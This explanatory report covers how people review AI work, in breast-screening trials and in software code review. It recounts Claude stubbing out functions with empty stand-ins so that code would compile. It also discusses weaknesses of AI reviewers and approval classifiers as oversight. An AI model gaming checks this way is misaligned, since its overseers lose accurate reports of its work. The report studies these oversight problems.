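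Norwegian data give a rough idea of how many cancers single reading might miss without that help. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, 69 of 949 cancers found at screening had an AI score below 10. For 21 of those 69, only one of the two radiologists had selected the mammogram for further discussion. If a programme had used only one of the two, chosen at random, to read these mammograms, it would have missed about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found at screening. Help from AI could plausibly outweigh this small loss.

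### Interval cancers

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers. Some grow too quickly to have been there at the screening, some don't show up on a mammogram, and some are visible but the radiologist misses them. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

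The number of cancers found at screening does not measure how many the radiologists missed. If reading most mammograms only once had caused radiologists to miss more cancers, some of the women with missed cancers would have developed symptoms over the next two years, and the AI group would have had more interval cancers. A computer had assigned the women to the two groups at random, so fast-growing cancers and cancers invisible on mammograms should have been about equally common in both.

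The researchers decided beforehand to accept the AI-supported method if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. This was a judgement about how much extra risk the saved work would justify. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The 95% range for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18. Even the top of that range, an 18% increase, was within the limit, so the AI-supported method passed.

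The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% range for the absolute difference of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women. At the worse end, the AI group would have had about 15 extra interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) summarised the result as a 12% reduction, but also quoted the researchers' warning that the trial was "not powered to show superiority".

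#### The extra cancers

The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Adding the cancers found at screening gives totals of 420 and 355. Two randomly assigned groups of almost the same size should develop about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more recorded.

Chance could explain part of the difference. Some of the rest are probably cancers that women in the control group also have, and that a later screening will find. In that case, AI helped radiologists find them early, which is the purpose of screening. But some may be cancers that would never have caused any harm, and finding those leads to unnecessary treatment, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The extra cancers also raise the AI group's measured sensitivity whether or not finding them helped anyone:

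338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%

It is fairly reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### PRAIM

The trial used one brand of X-ray machine, one AI product and radiologists from one reading centre. In the German PRAIM study, by contrast, 119 radiologists read mammograms from five manufacturers' machines. Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

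PRAIM kept double reading. The software, made by Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted radiologists if they cleared a mammogram it had classified as highly suspicious. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. If at least one of a woman's two radiologists used the AI viewer, she counted as part of the AI group.

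After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, or 17.6% more with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women in both groups. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

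The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so the adjustment accounts for much of the difference. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags before choosing their software. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This put more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan.

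The PRAIM researchers corrected for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the scans, and the result held up under other methods. That is fairly convincing, but researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded. If radiologists also chose the AI viewer for reasons that neither factor captures, those choices could explain some of the difference. MASAI avoided this problem by assigning women at random. PRAIM can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but it does make it less likely that MASAI's result was peculiar to one Swedish centre. Some of the PRAIM researchers work for Vara. Their 2025 paper has no figures for interval cancers.

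### One reader or none

When one radiologist reads a scan instead of two, someone can still notice a cancer that the software scored as low risk, but if no radiologist reads it, nobody can correct the mistake until the woman has symptoms or comes back for her next screening.

In one test of the first step, the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study described by Eisemann and colleagues, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The remaining radiologist and the AI together found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and led to 4% fewer women being called back.

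The evidence for having no radiologist read some mammograms is mostly hypothetical. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Radiologists would have had 57% less reading to do and would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group. But radiologists had found 20 cancers, 1.2% of the AI group's total, among its 154,891 "normal" mammograms, and those women would have received an all-clear. The calculation also leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

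A more cautious programme could leave unread only the mammograms with the lowest scores. In the Norwegian data, 22% of the mammograms had a score of 1, and they included three of the 949 cancers found at screening and 23 of the 305 interval cancers. Radiologists had not caught those 23 anyway, so leaving the mammograms unread would not have made things worse for these women. But it would remove any chance of a better reader catching such cancers in future.

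#### The rules on unread mammograms

Screening rules still rely on human readers. Germany's programme follows a binding national guideline and requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, and the European guidelines recommend two. Vara's software has the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in Europe, but only as a tool that displays and sorts mammograms to assist radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues wrote in 2025 that guidelines or similar rules still had to define, after an assessment of the risks and the law, when AI-supported reading could replace double reading.

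MASAI's final results make that change easier to justify. Gommers and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may consider the AI-supported method, and an expert panel sees a role for AI-supported reading in future screening in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But under the method tested, at least one radiologist reads every woman's mammograms, so the trial is not evidence for removing radiologists entirely. In the UK, the rules on automated decisions based on health data might also apply to an all-clear given without anyone reading the mammograms.

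Full automation has got further in diabetic eye screening than in breast screening. Sánchez describes a system that looks for eye damage in people with diabetes without a specialist checking its results. In a trial of 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set for the US Food and Drug Administration.

### When the AI is wrong

A first or second reader adds little if they simply accept the AI's answer. In a 2023 experiment described in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

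| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was correct | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that published the study, the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job. When the AI suggested a wrong rating, they did much better than the other groups but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

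These figures measure whether radiologists chose exactly the right category, and a slightly wrong category may not change a patient's care. They therefore don't mean that radiologists would miss half or more of the cancers an AI system misses. The experiment also used different mammograms for right and wrong suggestions, so if those with wrong suggestions were harder to read, that could explain some of the gap. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which is far from normal practice.

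A smaller study from July 2026 avoided some of these problems by having the same people read the same mammograms with and without a real AI product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers worked alone first and with AI six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that they also looked slightly less closely at these cases, but the change was tiny compared with the fall in sensitivity. Readers may often have looked at the right place and decided that nothing was wrong.

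False alarms from the AI did not do similar harm. When the AI had wrongly marked healthy women's mammograms, readers were right 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. This suggests that readers dismiss a mistaken mark more easily than they notice that a mark is missing, since a mark gives them something to examine.

Experience may protect people better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of healthy scans as unremarkable, instead of 63%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study had too few readers to rule out a modest effect on experts.

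### Why people miss rare things

Most women who attend screening don't have breast cancer, so a radiologist may read well over a hundred mammograms for each cancer. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested how the prevalence of cancer affects radiologists' readings, using 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who had cancer or developed it within two years. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had called back 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three radiologists then read the same mammograms, without AI, as a single set in which cancer was common. They identified 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women.

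The study radiologists did not know that half of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to flag a mammogram. Other possible reasons for the difference are that the original radiologists were different people, had information about symptoms and past biopsies, and were making decisions that affected real patients.

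Radiologists may also have good reason to be more cautious about raising an alarm when cancer is rare. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 700 of them have cancer, roughly the rate in MASAI.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women called back |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening rates (61% and 98%) | 427 | 1,986 |
| Rates in the cancer-rich set (81% and 67%) | 567 | 32,769 |

Radiologists who read as those in the study did would find 140 more cancers but call back almost 31,000 more healthy women, or 220 for each extra cancer. Few programmes could handle that many callbacks. So part of the prevalence effect is a change in how much evidence people want before they object, and telling them to concentrate harder may not change that.

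The effect matters for triage in any field. In the invented triage example, reviewers caught more errors because they had more time for each output. This study suggests that they may also catch more because errors are common in the pile they receive. For the same reason, if an employer tests managers by planting so many errors that they start to expect them, the managers will probably do better in the test than in their normal work.

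### Reducing these effects

The designers of MASAI tried to use the prevalence effect. They showed the risk scores to radiologists, hoping this would make them look harder at high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms about low-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". It is beneficial only if the scores are accurate, because a radiologist who expects a mammogram to be normal may be less likely to notice a cancer that the software scored too low.

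Both MASAI and PRAIM also delayed the AI's more specific advice, which gave radiologists a chance to form their own view first. In MASAI, they read the images before turning on the marks, and in PRAIM, the safety net appeared only after a radiologist had cleared the mammogram. This works less well for mammograms that the software rates as low-risk or normal, since radiologists see the score or tag before they start.

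Dratsch suggests showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but his experiment did not test any of these. General training may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice, although the training could have made them less easily misled.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

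Radiologists readily follow wrong advice in experiments, yet MASAI's radiologists did better with AI. The difference is largely in how often the advice was wrong. Researchers include many AI errors in experiments because they want to study them. In the eye-tracking study, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases.

Suppose there are 100 cancers in a screening programme and the AI misses ten. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, a radiologist working alone would find about seven of those ten, and one working with the AI would find about four. The AI would make up for those three if it helped the radiologist find three more of the other 90. So AI can improve the overall result even when automation bias is strong, though the gains and losses fall on different women.

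Radiologists don't accept everything the software suggests. In MASAI, they called back only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, even though they were instructed to call them back unless the finding was obviously false. In PRAIM, they rejected about half of the safety net's alerts. Only follow-up can show whether any of those rejections were mistakes.

It is much harder to tell whether radiologists trust a "normal" result too much. One worrying sign in PRAIM is that, among mammograms tagged as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. They also read the tagged mammograms faster than the others. The tag may have led them to miss cancers, but the figures come from only 45 cancers, and the radiologists' choice of software could have produced the same pattern.

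Long-term use of AI might also weaken the skills that make human review worthwhile. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have contributed. A screening programme could check for such a decline by occasionally having radiologists read mammograms without AI.

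### When other fields could copy this approach

Breast screening has several advantages that made it possible to test triage properly, and other fields have them to different degrees.

Outcomes in breast screening become known because a biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer and a registry records later diagnoses. Remortgage valuations and rejected job applications rarely produce such evidence, although an employer could get some by interviewing a random sample of low-scoring candidates.

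**Calibrated risk scores.** The people who set a threshold need to know how much risk lies on each side of it, which can change with the place and the software. The MASAI researchers expected about a tenth of mammograms to get the top score, but only 7.2% did. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Despite this improvement, a programme that kept the same threshold after the update would send different mammograms to a second reader. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction system that was already in use in hospitals when independent testing showed that it was poor at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not.

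Breast screening is a stable task because radiologists look at the same standard views of each breast and answer the same question every time. One year's results are therefore a reasonable guide to the next year's. This is somewhat true of valuing similar flats, but less true of summarising varied leases.

The researchers looked for interval cancers in all the women, including those whose mammograms only one radiologist had read. If they had followed up only the women whom radiologists called back, they could not have known whether single reading missed more disease. Lawyers come close to this full follow-up when they sample both read and discarded documents, but employers that wait for complaints do not.

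Even with all four, an organisation needs many cases to detect a small increase in a rare harm. MASAI followed more than 100,000 women and could still only rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 18%. A clinic that screened 5,000 women would expect about nine interval cancers, and a rise to 11 could easily be due to chance.

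## Software: AI-written code and human code review

Programmers can check AI-written code by running it and comparing what it does with what it should do, whereas valuers, recruiters and radiologists mostly can't check AI's work this way. Some software teams therefore merge AI-written code that nobody has read in full. This works best when the team already has thorough tests that the AI did not write. For other code, teams increasingly use a second AI system to review it, but that system may miss the same faults as the first.

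### How code review works

A programmer who wants to change a shared program edits a separate copy and proposes the difference as a "pull request". Another engineer reads the changed lines, then approves them or asks for corrections. Meanwhile, automated tests run the program and compare the results with the expected ones. If the tests pass and the reviewer approves, someone merges the change into the main version, which users may receive hours or months later.

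Reviewers do more than look for faults. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) also lists knowledge transfer and shared code quality as purposes of review, and describes review as the point where a second engineer decides whether to ship, edit or reject a change. If a change's author leaves the company, at least one colleague has seen how the code works, and tests can't replace that familiarity.

AI has made this routine harder to keep up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

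In public projects, much AI-written code gets no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% showed some human participation. The owner of a small project may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the 61% probably includes some code that a person read.

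### One company's reviewers under pressure

The best evidence from inside a company is He and colleagues' study of the firm whose technology chief wanted to double output. It covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

To estimate how much of this increase AI had caused, they compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Reviewers had to deal with all the extra changes, whatever the cause.

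The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without a comment stayed at roughly half of all pull requests, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read a good change carefully and had nothing to add. But reviewers commented on a smaller share of pull requests even as the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

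A study by He and colleagues measured the time from the first human review until someone merged or closed the pull request. This includes any time it sat waiting, and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no more rounds of review. Another study, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. It is therefore unclear whether AI-written code usually needs more rounds, but neither study suggests that people can review it faster.

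Changes that got a human comment also took longer to finish as volume rose. Before the surge, 90% of them were finished within about 63 hours of the first edit. The time needed to finish 90% peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered mainly because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

Code quality did not obviously collapse. Reversals did not rise, and the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. In the week after merging an AI-labelled change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to propose a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall.

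These are weak tests of what the lost reviews would have caught. The data do not include outages or customer complaints, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. The company may also have applied its AI label more often to safer changes. He and colleagues can therefore rule out a sudden and dramatic decline, but not a slow build-up of faults or of code that nobody understands.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

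A much more extreme case is Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs that has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Zig programmers have to manage much of the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes had been causing crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a form a computer can run, automatically rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner created Bun, used a pre-release Claude model for the translation, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project's success.

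The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation added 1,009,272 lines, and he merged it after 11 days. To read every added line in that time, working eight hours a day, he would have needed to read

1,009,272 ÷ (11 × 8) ≈ 11,500 lines an hour

or about three lines a second, while comparing them with the Zig version.

If we assume a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, reading the whole translation once would take about 2,520 hours, which is 63 working weeks for one person or 11 working days for 29 people. Sumner estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken three engineers a year, so reading it all would have taken a little over 40% as much labour. The AI would have cost around $165,000 at public prices, and reviewers paid $100 an hour would have cost about $250,000. Exhaustive review was possible, but it would have cost more than producing the code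 and removed much of the reason for using AI.

#### What replaced reading every line

Several dozen copies of Claude worked at once. One translated a file, at least two others reviewed the result, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the author's reasoning, and they were told to assume the code was wrong and find out why. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another component to close later, but then released the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but the component would have kept using memory that had already been released. A reviewer caught the error before the merge.

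Bun's existing tests provided a separate check. They were written in TypeScript, a third language, so they could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million individual checks. The translation had to pass the whole suite on six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped, and Sumner personally confirmed that the tests were running.

That precaution was sensible because when he had earlier asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but those functions did nothing. He noticed because he was monitoring the output, and he changed the instructions instead of repairing each function by hand.

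He also read the translation guide and a table of rules about memory, checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and compared "a lot of" the new code with the old. He does not say what share of the code he read. His review was proportionate, and he gave much of his attention to the process that produced the code.

#### The faults that emerged later

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, or things the translation had broken, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that registered a file for automatic reloading sat inside an internal check. Zig always runs the contents of such a check, but the similar-looking Rust version drops them from the released program. Automatic reloading therefore worked in the developers' test builds but failed for some users.

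Another fault might have been easier for a person to spot. Claude had set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. The placeholder cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A reviewer reading that file would have had a good chance of noticing the comment, but could easily have missed it after reading 500,000 lines of code.

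Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a good result for such a large change, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. But 19 counts only the faults somebody noticed, so it doesn't give the true error rate. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing the parts of Bun that interpret files, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Some of the faults behind those fixes may have been older than the translation.

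Sumner stresses that merging the code did not mean releasing it, and that he was not yet confident enough to release it. But Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was using the Rust version of Bun by 17 June, about five weeks after the merge. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code in July, when the latest numbered release of Bun was still the old version. Ordinary users were therefore running the Rust version while the team was still testing it, though Sumner says hardly any of them noticed.

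Bun was an unusually good candidate for this approach because it had three advantages that a team asking AI for a new payments system lacks. The old program already showed what the new one should do, and the team had built up its tests over five years. The Rust translation also follows the Zig original closely, so engineers who knew the old code could understand the new code, which preserved much of the shared knowledge that review normally spreads.

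### Tests and proofs as substitutes for reading

A team without good tests can ask AI to write some, but those tests may repeat any misunderstanding in the AI's code. Suppose a shop offers a discount on orders of £50 or more, and the AI takes this to mean orders above £50. If it also writes the tests, they may check that an order of exactly £50 gets no discount, and the faulty program will pass. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which tests written by language models reflected the models' own patterns of error, while human programmers' mistakes were much more varied. A person could reduce this risk by writing down the most important expected results before the AI writes the program. This takes far less time than reading all the code, but requires a clear idea of what the program should do.

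Mathematicians can sometimes go further and use a proof without reading it. With a proof assistant such as Lean, they write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and software checks that each step follows from the rules. The check works the same way however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI wrote it. If the checking software is sound, an accepted proof establishes the theorem as written.

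A person still has to check that the theorem matches what they meant to prove. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works and writes the theorem as "the output is always in increasing order". A program that discards its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the problem, because the theorem itself lacks the requirement that the output contain exactly the same items as the input.

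Definitions can cause similar trouble. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula that looks right to a mathematician may therefore mean something slightly different in Lean. The reader also needs to check that the proof doesn't rely on an assumption someone added to make it work.

Formal proof therefore replaces a long reading task with a shorter but more demanding one. This is very useful for a sorting program, where the correct theorem takes two lines. It is less useful for a web browser or a payroll system, because a complete statement of what the program should do could be nearly as long as the program and contain its own mistakes.

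Rust's compiler gives programmers a limited version of the same benefit. It can rule out certain memory errors in most of Bun's code, so reviewers don't have to look for them there. But it can't check whether Bun displays the right text. For example, it couldn't detect that one of the 19 regressions added a stray letter to package names on the screen, turning "oxfmt" into "oxfmtr".

### AI reviewers and their blind spots

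AI reviewers are attractive because they can read every change, however many there are. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads each proposed change to the codebase before anyone can merge it. Anthropic tested such reviews retrospectively and found that they would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

The company's existing checks had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is fairly impressive. If people catch 70% of faults and an AI reviewer catches a third of the rest, together they catch 80%. The result doesn't show how well the AI would do if people stopped reviewing, because the test left out the faults that people had caught. Anthropic presents the result as Claude finding mistakes that its engineers had missed. Now that Claude writes most of the code, the reviewer is mainly checking the work of a similar system, and it may do worse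 at that.

*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested whether AI models could recognise their own coding mistakes. The models had to update old code without changing its behaviour, and in 262 cases they changed it. When asked whether the new code still behaved the same way, the model that wrote it wrongly said yes in 83 of those cases (31.7%). Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. Models that made more errors were not necessarily worse at finding them. One changed the code's behaviour in 65% of cases and caught every error, while another changed it in 42% and caught none.

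This is close to the task in Bun, where most of the known regressions also came from code that looked equivalent but wasn't. A team could test its chosen model in the same way before relying on it. But the experiment doesn't prove that the models missed these errors because they had made the errors themselves. Some errors may be hard to see, and a different model or a person might have missed them too.

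A second review by the same model still adds some findings. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews by one model and found that 52.2% of all the problems reported appeared in both. If the two reviews reported the same number of problems, about 69% of the second review's findings would repeat the first's and 31% would be new, though some of the new ones could be false alarms.

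Using another company's model may not make the checks independent either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers, they would match by chance about 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

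*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human inspection. But it accepts that a model may overlook the same kinds of security flaws it tends to write, and that an AI may approve a change without comment where a person would say they were unsure. Its main remedy is to use several agents, preferably based on different models, and to merge a change only if they all agree. It also recommends training reviewing agents to flag uncertainty.

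Giving every agent a veto also produces more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good changes, independently of one another, 27% of good changes will receive at least one objection. According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), models can be too critical of correct code, and more elaborate instructions can make this worse. An AI that acts on a false alarm may break working code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* therefore judges reviewers by whether the final program is more correct than the original draft, and counts the faults they introduce as well as those they fix.

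Human reviewers may be most useful where they have information the AI lacks, such as what a customer actually asked for. Written requirements can give an AI reviewer some of this information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports that in one industrial trial, developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when the reviewer compared the code with human-written requirements. This suggests that developers found the suggestions more relevant, but it doesn't prove that the suggestions were right.

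### Which changes need a human reader

Companies have begun to decide which code people must read, but it can be hard for outsiders to determine what the rules are. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that one lasted six hours and stopped millions of customers from checking out or seeing their accounts and prices. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to changes engineers had made with AI's help.

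According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relays a Financial Times report, Amazon responded by requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon is therefore not a clear example of a company that tightened its rules.

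The reported rule would have had a practical problem anyway. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end, so a rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered nearly all of them. Each developer there produced about 40 AI-written pull requests a month. At that rate, a senior engineer who approved the work of five junior colleagues would receive 200 a month, or ten every working day. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would take more than three hours a day, and the engineer would probably approve some without properly reviewing them.

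*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have policies that generally permit AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, stay involved and remain accountable for the result. This makes contributors responsible for checking the code they submit, which is fair to volunteer maintainers. However, maintainers can't easily tell whether a contributor has understood the code.

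Sorting changes by the damage they could do seems more useful than sorting them by who or what wrote them. A team might require a person to read any change that affects payments, passwords or the deletion of customer data, and let AI reviewers and tests handle a new button colour. The team should also consider whether it could undo the change quickly, since a leaked password is harder to reverse than a faulty page layout. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, setting targets for the depth of review, and tracking the code that people no longer read.

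Sorting Bun's code by risk would help reviewers, but it could miss some errors. About 27,000 lines are in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't give its usual guarantees about memory. At 400 lines an hour, one person could read them in about 68 hours, although understanding the surrounding code would take longer. That would be a reasonable use of two weeks. But the error in the storage block's size was a single ordinary-looking number, and most sorting methods would have classed it as low-risk. Code review should therefore include a random sample of the items that look safe, as the review of valuations should.

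Each method of checking leaves a different gap:

| Check | What it does well | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Catch changes in behaviour that they cover | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Tests by the AI that wrote the code | Catch slips in carrying out its plan | A misunderstanding behind both the code and the tests |
| AI reviewer | Reads every change and finds many plausible-looking mistakes | Errors that it shares with the author |
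| Human review of risky changes | Uses scarce time where mistakes cost most | Faults in changes wrongly sorted as safe |
| Formal proof | Establishes that the code meets a precise statement | A statement that leaves something out |

Independence matters here as it does between two human checkers, so three AI reviewers based on the same model probably add less than one AI reviewer and a good set of human-written tests.

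### Approval requests from coding agents

A coding agent may also pause for the user's approval before it deletes a file or runs a command. In principle, this is exhaustive review of the agent's actions, and a developer may have to make dozens or hundreds of approval decisions in a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Like a recruiter's low reversal rate, this doesn't prove that the review is nominal, because most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Plans are longer and arrive less often, and people may reject one because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that users pay more attention when deciding the direction of the work.

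Many users also avoid the approval requests. About half the users of the command-line version have written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

To test how well people review the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the displayed text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The underlying command was unchanged, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

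Anthropic tested "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier decides whether each action can go ahead, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that it had allowed.

By these figures, adding a person to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943, and the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands it missed, or about 16. They caught six, perhaps because the commands the classifier missed also looked less alarming to people.

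The study has limitations. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for many customers from 14 August. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's data was at risk. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and real developers who did three times as well would miss most of them.

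Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because another AI model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval on may have been doing riskier work.

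Auto mode returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so a person then gets a request because something unusual has happened, rather than for a routine action such as listing files. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. Users who follow this advice will have far fewer requests to read, which should help, since the testers did worst after seeing dozens.
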